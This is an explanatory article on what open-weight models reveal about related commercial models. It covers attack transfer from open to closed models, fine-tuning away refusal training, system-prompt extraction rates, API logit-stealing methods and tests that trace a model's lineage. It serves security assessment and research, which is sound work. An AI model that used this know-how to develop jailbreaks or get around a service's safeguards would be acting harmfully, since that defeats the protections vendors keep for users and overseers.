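# What an open-weight model reveals about its commercial counterpart: attack transfer and the placement of safeguards

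## What an open model and a commercial model can share

An open-weight model, or open model, is an AI model whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it. Many of these developers also sell closed models, which customers can use only over the internet. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025 and continued to sell the closed models behind ChatGPT. Meta published Muse Spark Open on October 15, 2026, and keeps the parameters of other Muse models private.

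Anyone can study the open model as closely as they like. How much they learn about a commercial variant (a closed model or service related to the open one by weights, training recipe or developer) depends on what the two share. They may share every parameter, or little more than a vocabulary and some behaviors.

### How a model gets its weights

Both open and closed language models consist mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, CBS News says these numbers represent the model's knowledge. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, 42 billion of which are active at any one step. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own hardware, read every intermediate number in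 its calculations and train it further.

A tokenizer uses a fixed list of text fragments, and a rule for cutting text into them, to turn each sentence into a row of numbered tokens. The network receives only these numbers. A common word may be one token and a rare surname four or five. Two models with the same tokenizer receive the same row of numbers from the same text, which matters a lot to someone who tunes an input on one model to use on the other.

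Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the network gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. Developers can add a safeguard at this stage by leaving hazardous material out of the data. Post-training then turns the network into an assistant by training it to imitate example answers and using reinforcement learning to strengthen behaviour that earns a high score.

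Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, is part of post-training. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned, such as French grammar, so anyone who has the model file also has that tendency and can train it away. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the released models (train them further) to get past refusals, and that it could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at NYU, went further and told CBS News that safeguards on an open model are "effectively meaningless". That seems about right if an attacker is willing to retrain the model, but too strong for someone who runs it as published.

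### One request through a commercial service

Suppose a pharmacology student asks a commercial chatbot which common medicines are dangerous in combination. Services differ in which of the following steps they run, but a fully equipped one works roughly like this:

1. An input filter reads the question. This is a separate classifier, usually much smaller than the main model, which estimates whether a request falls into a forbidden category and can block it. The download does not contain the vendor's filter.
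2. The service puts a system prompt in front of the question: standing instructions from the vendor about the assistant's role, tone and limits. A download contains the training that makes the model heed such instructions, while the vendor's own text stays on its servers.
3. The tokenizer converts everything into tokens, and the model writes an answer or declines. All of this is in the download.
4. An output filter reads the answer before the student does. It can catch cases that the input filter misses, since a harmless-looking question sometimes draws a harmful answer. It stays with the vendor.
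5. Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, over days or weeks. Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, banned and reported accounts that had misused them, as CBS News reported. Somebody running a downloaded model has no account to lose.

The filters and the monitoring are safety layers, meaning safeguards that the service adds around the model, rather than layers of the neural network. A release can include much more than the weights and still omit these safeguards. For example, the collection that accompanies Meta's *muse glimmer*, a smaller open model from August 2026, offers parts that run the model or make it faster: full-precision weights, compressed builds for several kinds of hardware, a component that feeds images to the model, and a small helper model that drafts tokens for the large one.

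A person who tests a downloaded model sees only its refusal training. The commercial service combines that training with filters, so a person testing it often cannot tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the exchange. For Meta's hosted Muse Spark, Built In's *Muse Spark Is Meta's Biggest AI Bet Yet* mentions both safety training and additional guardrails, which an outsider encounters together.

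### Five relations between an open and a closed model

An open model and a commercial model are most closely related when the commercial service runs the same weights with added safeguards. Baseten, Groq, Together AI and several other hosting companies offer Muse Spark Open as a service, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026). An attacker who has practised on the downloaded model faces the same network on these services. Each host chooses its own safeguards, so an assessor has to check them host by host. The weights can also differ slightly, because developers and hosts compress models to save memory, and a compressed copy can respond differently in borderline cases. Meta cut Muse Glimmer from more than 55 GB to under 20 GB by storing each weight in roughly 4 bits, as Business Today reported in *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight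 AI model*.

*A commercial derivative of open weights* is a closed product that a company makes by training an open model further. It usually keeps the original tokenizer and architecture, but how much of the refusal training it keeps depends on what the company trained on. Licences allow for such products. Muse Spark Open's lets developers train variants and distil smaller models from it, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, though a company with more than $20 million in gross revenue over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Meta before it offers the model or its derivative outputs through an API. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, sets no such revenue limit. Identifying a particular derivative is harder than showing that the licence permits one, since the seller can use its own brand and leave outsiders to infer the base model.

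Meta's own release went the other way, from closed to open. Mark Zuckerberg promised in August to publish "the weights for Muse Spark 1.2", as The Indian Express reported in *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). The model released in October was Muse Spark 1.2 with further safety training to suit use outside the controls of Meta's services, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), which relays a report by the technology site SiliconANGLE. If that is right, the open and closed versions share a lineage and nearly all their training, but differ in the safety behaviour that matters to an attacker. Meta's developer site also lists Muse Spark 1.3, so a paying customer may well be using a later model than the one the download is based on.

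*A separate open model from the same developer* has different weights from the commercial model but shares its tools, data-cleaning methods and safety policies. The best-documented example is OpenAI's gpt-oss and its closed o3 and o4-mini. Another is probably Meta's Muse Spark Open and the more advanced Muse Wonder, which Meta keeps closed. TechCentral.ie reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta representative Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as the reasons for generally not opening the most advanced technology.

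*An open model distilled from a closed one* has learned from the closed model's outputs. According to Business Today, Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, learned mostly from the larger Muse Spark through what Meta calls logit distillation. At each step, a language model computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. In logit distillation, the smaller model trains to reproduce all these scores, including those of the tokens the larger model didn't pick, which gives it far more information than finished answers would. Meta then trained it on longer, agent-heavy material, and after that with a mixture of example answers, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which the smaller model writes the text and the larger model's scores are used to correct it.

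The basic form of logit distillation requires the teacher and student to use the same tokenizer, so Glimmer and Muse Spark presumably do. It is less clear whether the student also learned the teacher's refusals. That would depend on how many of the distillation prompts the teacher refuses and how much of the learned behavior later training stages overwrote.

Finally, two models may have *no relation*, which an outsider can presume but hardly prove. The open gpt-oss-120b and Meta's closed Muse Wonder are presumably such a pair. But text written by one company's models can end up in another's training data through the web, and some developers distil competitors' models without announcing it. "No relation" is still a sensible starting guess about two models from different companies. Unrelated pairs also provide a baseline, since some attacks transfer even between them, and success on a related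 pair means most when it exceeds that baseline.

### What gpt-oss shares with OpenAI's closed models

OpenAI disclosed more about the two gpt-oss models than vendors usually do, in the model card and in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the announcement published the same day. The following table lists what the two documents contain for readers who want to draw conclusions about the closed models from the open ones.

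| Part | In gpt-oss | Connection with closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | 201,088 tokens, named o200k_harmony | Extends the o200k tokenizer of GPT-4o and o4-mini with tokens for the chat format |
| Pre-training data | Text only, trillions of tokens, up to June 2024 | OpenAI reused GPT-4o's data filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards |
| Post-training | Example answers, then large-scale reinforcement learning | A process "similar" to o4-mini's, with reinforcement learning "similar" to o3's |
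| Refusals | Training to follow OpenAI's safety policies by default | Scores on disallowed requests generally on par with o4-mini's |
| Ranking of instructions | System, developer, user, assistant, tool | The same system and developer roles as in OpenAI's API |
| Safety layers | None; whoever deploys the model must add them | OpenAI's API and products have system-level protections |

The tokenizer is the best-established shared component. The overlap is exact and can be checked, so gpt-oss and o4-mini split ordinary text into the same tokens. This is also why researchers can learn something about closed models from unusual tokens found through gpt-oss. The shared data filters are well established too, but it is easy to infer too much from them. They clean training data and play no part in handling a user's request. OpenAI ran GPT-4o's filters over gpt-oss's data, but that does not mean the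 two models were trained on the same data.

Further down the table, almost everything depends on what "similar" means. OpenAI says gpt-oss has a personality like that of the models in ChatGPT because its reinforcement learning was similar, which suggests that some traits do carry over. But the model card also reports a large difference between gpt-oss and a closed model. OpenAI tested whether a user could get a model to reveal its system prompt when the prompt forbade it. The closed o4-mini kept the prompt secret in 99.3% of tests and gpt-oss-120b in 83.2%, although OpenAI had trained the open model to rank system messages above user messages. OpenAI says it does not yet know why gpt-oss does worse on such tests. An outsider who judged o4-mini from tests of the open model alone would have thought its system prompt much easier to extract than it is.

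Unlike o4-mini, the larger gpt-oss model, which has 116.8 billion parameters, does not accept images. It was also less accurate on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, answering 16.8% correctly compared with 23.4% for o4-mini. It exposes its full chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. OpenAI did not directly optimise this text during training and warns developers not to show it to users without filtering or summarising it, because it can contain language that the safety policies would not allow in an answer.

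The two documents are vague about the origin of the training data. OpenAI writes that it trained gpt-oss with "techniques informed by" its most advanced internal models, including o3. This could mean that engineers reused lessons and code, or that o3 wrote or graded some of the training answers. In the second case, gpt-oss is partly a distilled model and should resemble o3 more closely than a separate model would. The card's description of training does not make clear which is meant. It also does not state whether the refusal training of gpt-oss and o4-mini used the same example requests, which is probably the most useful thing to know when predicting one model's refusals from the other's.

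### The attacker's problem

Security researchers classify attackers by their access to the target model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights. A black-box attacker sees only its answers. On a commercial service, those answers have usually passed through filters, and the attacker needs an account that the vendor can close. A no-box attacker has neither the weights nor the answers before launching the attack. Someone who plants instructions on a web page, hoping that a company's assistant will read them and abandon its user's task (a prompt injection), is often in this position and so cannot test the attack on that assistant first.

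Everyone has white-box access to an open model. An attacker can use it as the source model, on which to develop an attack against the closed model, the target. The attack may be a prompt injection or a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to give an answer it was trained to refuse. On the source model, the attacker can calculate how each change to the input shifts the answer, and can fail as many times as needed without anyone noticing. The attack transfers if it also works on the target model. If the two models have the same weights, the attack only has to get past the target's system prompt and safety layers. If the models are separate, or one is distilled from the other, the attack also has to work on a different network.

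The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful on a given model:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{successful attempts}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

Another language model normally judges whether an attack succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) depends on how strict that judge is and on whether an attacker gets one try per request or fifty. In a test reported in the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests that its models should refuse and had a language model grade the answers. On prompts about non-violent crime, 97.9% of gpt-oss-120b's answers and 98.0% of o4-mini's passed, so their ASRs were 2.1% and 2.0%.

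The similar attack success rates of gpt-oss-120b (2.1%) and o4-mini (2.0%) do not show that attacks transfer from one model to the other, because the models may have failed on different prompts. The transfer success rate (TSR) measures the share of all attack prompts that succeed on both source and target, and here it could be anywhere from zero to 2.0%. If it were 1%, nearly half of the jailbreaks that work on gpt-oss-120b would also work on o4-mini, and an attacker would gain a lot by practising on the open model. Two unconnected models with these rates would have a TSR of about 0.04% by chance (2.1% of 2.0%), and at that level success on gpt-oss-120b would not help an attacker predict success on o4-mini.

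## Finding out from outside which open model a commercial one is related to

Attackers and outside assessors who want to develop jailbreaks on an open model have to choose which one to use, and a jailbreak tuned on an unrelated model may work poorly against the target. OpenAI has described what gpt-oss shares with its closed models, but a company that builds its product on another developer's weights may choose not to disclose this. Outsiders can still detect the relation from a model name left in the service's interface, how the service splits text into tokens, the probabilities it assigns to them, or its answers.

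### A model name in an API response

Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 on March 19, 2026. The launch post advertised "frontier-level" coding and did not name the model Cursor had started from, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* points out. Within hours a developer called Fynn inspected the service's API responses and found an internal identifier, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. Kimi K2.5 is an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning. (The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees with the discovery, so it isn't clear who got there first.)

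An identifier like this is strong evidence, though engineers sometimes leave an old label after they swap the model behind it. The name a model gives when asked is much weaker evidence, since models pick up such claims from text that other models wrote. In Cursor's case, both companies confirmed the link within days. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that it "was a miss" not to mention Kimi from the start. Moonshot's Kimi account wrote that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation and that Cursor used it under an authorised commercial partnership (post reproduced in Willison, 2026).

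The confirmation established that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. Cursor's Lee Robinson said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total training compute, which means Cursor used roughly three times as much for its own training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pre-training on mostly code, then reinforcement learning that updated every parameter, with rewards for things like coding style and sensible use of tools. Outsiders can't tell from this how much of Kimi's refusal training survived.

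Knowing a model's lineage can stay useful for more than one version. Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May, on the same Kimi checkpoint, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). That knowledge can also become outdated without notice. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor has since told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

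### What the gpt-oss vocabulary gave away about GPT-5

Many vendors report how many tokens they billed for each request, and an assessor can compare those counts with the counts an open model's tokenizer gives for the same text. Text in several scripts works best, because tokenizers differ most in how they split text in rarer languages. A mismatch is fairly good evidence that the commercial model isn't a simple derivative of the open one, since a company that changes the tokenizer has to retrain a good part of the model. A match is much weaker evidence that the two are related, because anyone can adopt a published tokenizer for a model they train from scratch.

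The vocabulary that gpt-oss shares with OpenAI's closed models was already public, so outsiders did not need to detect the connection. The gpt-oss release also made public the embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for each token. The model looks up a token's row as its first step in processing that token. In September 2025 an independent researcher used this table to learn something about GPT-5, whose weights OpenAI keeps private.

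He first measured the length of each row, its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Many training procedures shrink all weights slightly at every step, so the row of a token that never appears should end near zero. About 936 tokens had norms of around 2, and he concluded that they had probably never occurred in training. Tokens with norms above 200 included common words like "accordingly" and "code", which is not very surprising. But the longest rows for non-Latin text included names and slogans of Chinese gambling and adult websites, along with some words in Abkhaz and Armenian. It is hard to see why these would be so important in a model, and he had no explanation for their high norms either.

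Some of these strings are glitch tokens, which a model handles strangely because they rarely or never appeared in its training data. When he asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

He then took the 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms and asked GPT-5, its mini and nano versions, and the two gpt-oss models to translate each one and name its language. Each model got four tries per token. If a model translates such a token correctly, the token must have appeared in its training data, because the model has no access to the characters inside the token and can't work out the meaning from them. Claude 4, the control, was always right, as expected of a model with a different tokenizer, which presumably splits the same strings into ordinary pieces.

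If a token counts as recognised when a model was right in at least two of four tries, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 agree on roughly two thirds of the tokens in the published table. Given how many tokens each recognised, chance alone would produce agreement on a little under half. In most of the disagreements, GPT-5 recognised the token and gpt-oss-120b did not. The overlap is therefore real but modest, and the measurement is noisy with so few tries per token.

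The researcher also tried to find out where the strings had come from. Tokens with more search hits on GitHub tended to get more correct answers across the GPT models, with a Spearman correlation of 0.448 (a comparison of rankings in which 1 means identical order). GitHub is a plausible source because it hosts lists of spam phrases for content moderation. But, as he acknowledged, a phrase that is common on GitHub is probably common elsewhere too, so the correlation doesn't show that the strings came from GitHub.

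When he posted the study to a forum, a commenter objected that embedding norm reflects many causes and that only ablations (retraining with one factor changed) could separate them. The argument about unused tokens, for instance, assumes a particular form of weight shrinkage and that the model doesn't reuse the same table at its output, where even an unused token's row gets adjusted. I think this objection seriously weakens the claims about how OpenAI trained the model, but it affects the test on GPT-5 much less. That test used the norms only to pick candidates, and its evidence was GPT-5's answers.

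The case establishes a shared vocabulary, which was already public, and perhaps some shared training data. The evidence for shared data is weaker than it looks, because any two developers who crawl the web will collect some of the same spam. An unrelated model with OpenAI's tokenizer would have been a better control than Claude, because it would have the same difficulty with the same strings. The study contains almost no evidence about safeguards. GPT-5 translated one explicit phrase without refusing, though it played down the meaning, and an attacker can learn very little from this about how GPT-5 handles a dangerous request.

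### What output probabilities reveal

The scores from which a model picks its next token carry a trace of the network that made them. The last step of a typical language model is a multiplication:

$$\ell = W h$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal summary of the text so far, a list of $d$ numbers, and $W$ is a fixed matrix that turns it into $\ell$, a list of $v$ scores, one per token. The vocabulary is much larger than the summary. For a model like OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, $v$ is about 100,000 and $d$ about 4,096. Whatever the prompt, every list of scores the model produces is therefore a weighted sum of the same $d$ columns of $W$.

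An outsider who collects enough complete lists can see this limit. Each of the first 4,096 lists generally adds a new direction, and every later list is a combination of earlier ones. New directions stop appearing after $d$ lists, where $d$ is the model's hidden size. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used this to estimate a hidden size of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo, with under $1,000 of queries. At about the same time, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole final matrix of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to symmetries, for less than $20. The hidden sizes were 1,024 and 2,048.

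A mismatch in hidden size makes it very unlikely that a commercial model is a plain derivative of an open one, but a match is weak evidence because many open models have a hidden size of 4,096. The full set of score lists that a model can produce is far more specific, and Finlayson and colleagues treat it as a signature. Anyone can compute an open model's signature from its published output matrix $W$ and check whether a single complete score list from the service fits it. A fit would be close to proof that the service uses that matrix. A failure to fit is harder to interpret, because even small updates to $W$ change the signature, so a derivative whose maker retrained all the weights would fail too.

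Both methods relied on an API option that let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. Raising a token's score brought it into the short list of probabilities that the API returned, so a customer could collect the probabilities for the entire vocabulary a few tokens at a time. OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs in 2024 after the researchers disclosed the attack. At OpenAI, raising a token's score no longer changes the probabilities that the API reports.

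Even a short list of scores can be informative. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 scores, which an adversary could get through a standard API, were enough to recover, with better than chance accuracy, details of a model's input that nobody had asked the model about. That result concerns inputs and does not establish that 20 scores can also identify a parent model. It does suggest that vendors who cut the list to 20 are probably revealing more than they intended.

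### Comparing a suspect with its possible parents

If a service returns only text, an assessor can still compare answers. Two models that often continue a sentence with the same word may be related, but good models agree on a lot anyway, so the raw rate of agreement means little. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, solve this with control models, which resemble the candidate parent in purpose and ability but cannot be ancestors of the suspect. Their test runs as follows:

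1. Choose the candidate parent and a set of controls.
2. Send the suspect and all these models the same random short prompts, leaving out any with an obvious next word. Record only the first token of each reply.
3. For the candidate and each control, compute the share of prompts on which its token matches the suspect's.
4. For each control, calculate how likely a gap as large as the observed one would be if the candidate were really no closer to the suspect than the control is. This is the p-value.
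5. Sort the p-values and compare each with a threshold that allows for the number of comparisons (the Holm-Bonferroni method). Conclude that the suspect derives from the candidate only if the candidate beats every control.

Suppose the assessor sends 1,000 prompts and the candidate's token matches the suspect's on 400 of them, a share $\mu$ of 0.40. For a control with share $\mu_i$, step 4 uses

$$z = \frac{\mu - \mu_i}{\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})/T}}$$

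where $T$ is the number of prompts and $\bar{p}$ the average of the two shares. With three invented controls, the result looks like this:

| Control | Matches out of 1,000 | z | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 7.2 | under 0.000001 | 0.017 |
| B | 300 | 4.7 | about 0.000001 | 0.025 |
| C | 360 | 1.8 | 0.033 | 0.050 |

The candidate passes all three comparisons, so the test's verdict is that the suspect derives from it. But that verdict depends on the comparison with control C. If C had matched on 370 prompts instead of 360, its p-value would be 0.084 and the test would find no derivation. With 3,000 prompts and those same match rates, the p-value would drop to about 0.008 and the test would find derivation again.

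Nikolić and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they tried the test on more than 600 public models. With up to 1,000 prompts, about 95% of the derivations it reported were real. With more prompts, it found more of the true derivations, eventually 80 to 90%, but precision fell somewhat because it also picked up small similarities between models with no common ancestor. The choice of controls mattered even more. On the more varied of their two collections, a random set of only four controls gave a precision below 10%, because if all the controls are general chatbots, for example, any two coding models look suspiciously similar.

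These figures may not carry over to a commercial service. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and most commercial ones are presumably far larger. A chat service also wraps each question in its own format and system prompt, which changes the first token of a reply for reasons unrelated to ancestry. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) measured this effect in *Stemma*, scoring tests by the chance that a related pair ranks above an unrelated one, where 0.5 is guessing. The test by Nikolić's group scored 0.99 when both models received raw text. When the fingerprint came from a pre-trained model on raw text and many suspects ran in chat format, the same test scored 0.46.

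Stemma gives models multiple-choice questions and compares their answers. It keeps questions that the open model reliably gets wrong and that an unrelated model answers differently. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a relationship than shared correct answers, because unrelated models can both get a question right. In one illustration, an instruction-tuned version of the open model Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent on 32 of 40 random questions, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched the parent on 21. On 40 questions selected by Stemma, the tuned version matched on 39 and the unrelated model on 10.

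Across 770 pairs of public models, Stemma identified 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. It also remained accurate when the researchers changed system prompts and sampling settings or added retrieved documents, which is encouraging for tests on commercial services. But a 1% false-positive rate is still a problem in wide searches. An assessor who compares one service with 50 open models, one of them the true parent, should expect about one false match in every two searches, and more than a third of all matches would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a score as the sole basis for an accusation.

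### Checking whether a service runs the published weights

An assessor may have a narrower question, such as whether a host that advertises an open model serves the weights its developer released. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test for this. The assessor samples several answers to each prompt from both the official weights and the service, then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two from different sources match at 9. The distance between the sources is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6, whereas identical models would give about zero. To check whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the assessor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time.

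With 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration, such as compression or a watermark, about 77% of the time. Gao's group ran it on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 each, and 11 differed from Meta's weights. A few differed from the official model more than a different model would have. Someone who had tested the downloaded Llama's safeguards could not have assumed that those 11 endpoints behaved the same way.

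The equality test is too sensitive to show whether one model is derived from another. It often detected fine-tuning of a Llama model on just 1,000 examples, so a derived model would fail it almost as surely as an unrelated one. The distances between models' text are more useful here, because among 13 models, those from the same family produced more similar text than models of similar size from different families.

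*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to resellers who claim to offer official models such as GPT-5, and also used a second method that identifies models from their replies. At one reseller, the models sold as "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" both gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official models on two sets of science and mathematics questions. The paper cautions that a pass covers only the questions sampled and does not certify that a reseller serves the real model.

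### What a vendor can and cannot hide

Vendors can easily remove names from their API responses, though Cursor's experience suggests that some forget to. Hiding the tokenizer is harder. A vendor could stop reporting token counts and charge by the character, but customers would still see the odd replies that glitch tokens cause. A vendor can also withhold output probabilities, but some customers use them to judge how confident a model is. Finlayson and colleagues found no obvious way to keep the full interface and hide the signature without drastically changing the architecture.

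A vendor can't withhold the model's answers, because customers pay for them, but it can make them less revealing. Nikolić's group and Zhang's both assume that nobody is trying to evade the test. Stemma draws its questions from a public exam set, so a vendor could train a model to answer that set differently, though assessors can respond with private questions. Heavy further training also weakens the resemblance. Composer 2 would be hard to trace with any of these tests, because three quarters of its compute was used after Kimi. For most companies, though, training long enough to remove the resemblance would cost much of what they saved by starting from open weights.

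A vendor that releases its own open model has usually already announced how that model is related to its commercial one, and should assume attackers know. It can keep private its filters, its refusal-training examples, and how much later training has changed the commercial model's refusals. None of the lineage tests measures these, so even an assessor who is certain of the parent model has to test how the service responds to requests it should decline.

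## How well the open model predicts the commercial model's answers and refusals

An assessor who knows that a commercial model is related to an open one can ask the open model a question and use its answer to guess how the commercial model would respond. Leaving attacks aside, the guess may be wrong because the two models make different mistakes, refuse different requests, or draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests in different places. Researchers have measured shared mistakes across hundreds of models. There is much less evidence on refusals, and most of it compares refusal rates rather than responses to individual requests.

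### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It does this for 349 open models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and for 71 models, many of them closed, on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard.

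When two models both answered a Hugging Face question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Most of those questions have ten options. On Helm, where questions have four options, the average was 60% and chance would give 33%. An outsider could therefore predict a fair share of a commercial model's mistakes from almost any open model, related or not.

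To find out what a shared origin adds to this, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all the pairs. The last row below combines three of their coefficients.

| Agreement when both models are wrong | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models of average accuracy, no shared origin | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Added by a shared developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by a shared architecture | 7.6 points | not available |
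| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.6 points |

Among the open models, a shared developer and architecture together raise the expected agreement from about 40% to 54%. On Helm, which includes the commercial models, a shared developer raises agreement about a sixth as much as high accuracy does. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well resumes fitted job descriptions, the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from zero. A strong open model from a competitor probably predicts a strong commercial model's mistakes better than a weak open model from the same company does.

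These averages understate how alike closely related models are. "Architecture" here means the software class that runs the model, so Falcon3 counts as the same architecture as Meta's Llama although a different developer made it. The 7.6 points therefore average true derivatives together with models that only use the same code. On Helm, two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently a version of the other with vision added, chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. The highest agreement was 99.87%, between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relation between them.

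Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether unrelated models become more alike as they improve. Their measure starts from

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement between two models and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Their version, called CAPA, also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so a confident shared mistake counts for more than a near-tie.

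The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. This excludes most pairs in which one model was distilled or further trained from the other. Similarity rose clearly with accuracy on both benchmarks, and harder questions explained little of the rise. If the trend has continued, today's strong models share even more mistakes with their competitors, and an outsider learns less from knowing that two models are related. However, both studies used multiple-choice questions, so their figures may not carry over to long answers.

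Goel and colleagues also found that a language model acting as judge gives higher marks to models that make the same mistakes as it does, which is a problem for anyone comparing an open model with its relative. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). An assessor should at least use a judge from a third developer and check a sample of its marks by hand.

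OpenAI published scores for gpt-oss and o4-mini, but not how often they make the same mistakes. The scores suggest that the open model predicts o4-mini's performance fairly well in some areas and poorly in others. On a college-level exam in French, gpt-oss-120b answered 84.6% of questions correctly and o4-mini 87.4%. In Yoruba, they scored 62.4% and 70.8%. On questions about people, gpt-oss-120b gave a wrong answer 49.1% of the time and o4-mini 36.1%. On realistic health conversations, the open model scored higher, at 57.6% against 50.1%.

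### Unsafe answers from gpt-oss and o4-mini

The gpt-oss model card has the most useful published comparison of safety behaviour between an open model and a closed one from the same developer. For disallowed requests and jailbreaks, the scores are the share of answers that a grading model did not label unsafe. For instruction priority, they are the share of tests in which the model followed the higher-ranking message. The averages below are unweighted means of the card's categories.

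| Test (higher is better) | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disallowed requests** | | | |
| Standard set, average of 8 categories | 99.4% | 98.7% | +0.7 |
| Harder set, average of 11 categories | 88.2% | 82.6% | +5.6 |
| Harder set: threatening harassment | 83.2% | 69.5% | +13.7 |
| Harder set: extremism | 93.2% | 93.2% | 0 |
| Harder set: non-violent wrongdoing | 69.2% | 65.8% | +3.4 |
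| Harder set: violent wrongdoing | 81.7% | 84.5% | −2.8 |
| **Known jailbreaks**, average of 4 categories | 98.6% | 98.2% | +0.4 |
| **Priority of instructions** | | | |
| Keep the system prompt secret | 83.2% | 99.3% | −16.1 |
| Withhold "access granted" from a user who tries to force it | 78.0% | 91.7% | −13.7 |
| Protect a phrase, system message | 91.2% | 93.7% | −2.5 |
| Protect a password, system message | 96.5% | 98.2% | −1.7 |
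| Protect a phrase, developer message | 90.9% | 91.2% | −0.3 |
| Protect a password, developer message | 100% | 94.7% | +5.3 |

The close match on the standard set and on known jailbreaks is weak evidence that the models are related, because both score near 100% and so have little room to differ. OpenAI plans to stop publishing the standard set for the same reason. The harder set, made up of long conversations closer to real use, is more informative. On that set, the open model gave fewer unsafe answers than the closed one in nine of eleven categories, so it would have been wrong to assume that the open model was less strict.

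The open model gives a fair idea of where o4-mini is weakest. When the eleven categories are ranked by score for each model, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of about 0.79, and non-violent wrongdoing comes last in both. This agreement may not be due to the models' similar training. gpt-oss-120b's ranking also correlates at about 0.73 with that of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model without the reasoning training, and some categories may contain requests that are harder for any model. Measuring how much the shared developer contributes would require a comparison with a model from another company.

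The open model poorly predicts how the commercial model prioritizes instructions. OpenAI points out that a developer who writes a protective system message for gpt-oss may get less protection from it than OpenAI gets from the same approach with o4-mini. The two open models also predict each other poorly in this area. Compared with the larger model, gpt-oss-20b protected a phrase in the developer message less often (66.1% of tests, 25 points lower) but kept the system prompt secret more often (88.1%).

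All these figures count unsafe answers. A model can avoid those by refusing or by giving a harmless, useful reply, and the figures don't distinguish between the two. They also don't count refusals of innocent questions, so the table is little help to an outsider who wants to know whether a commercial assistant will refuse a nurse's question about overdoses.

### Equal refusal rates can hide different refusals

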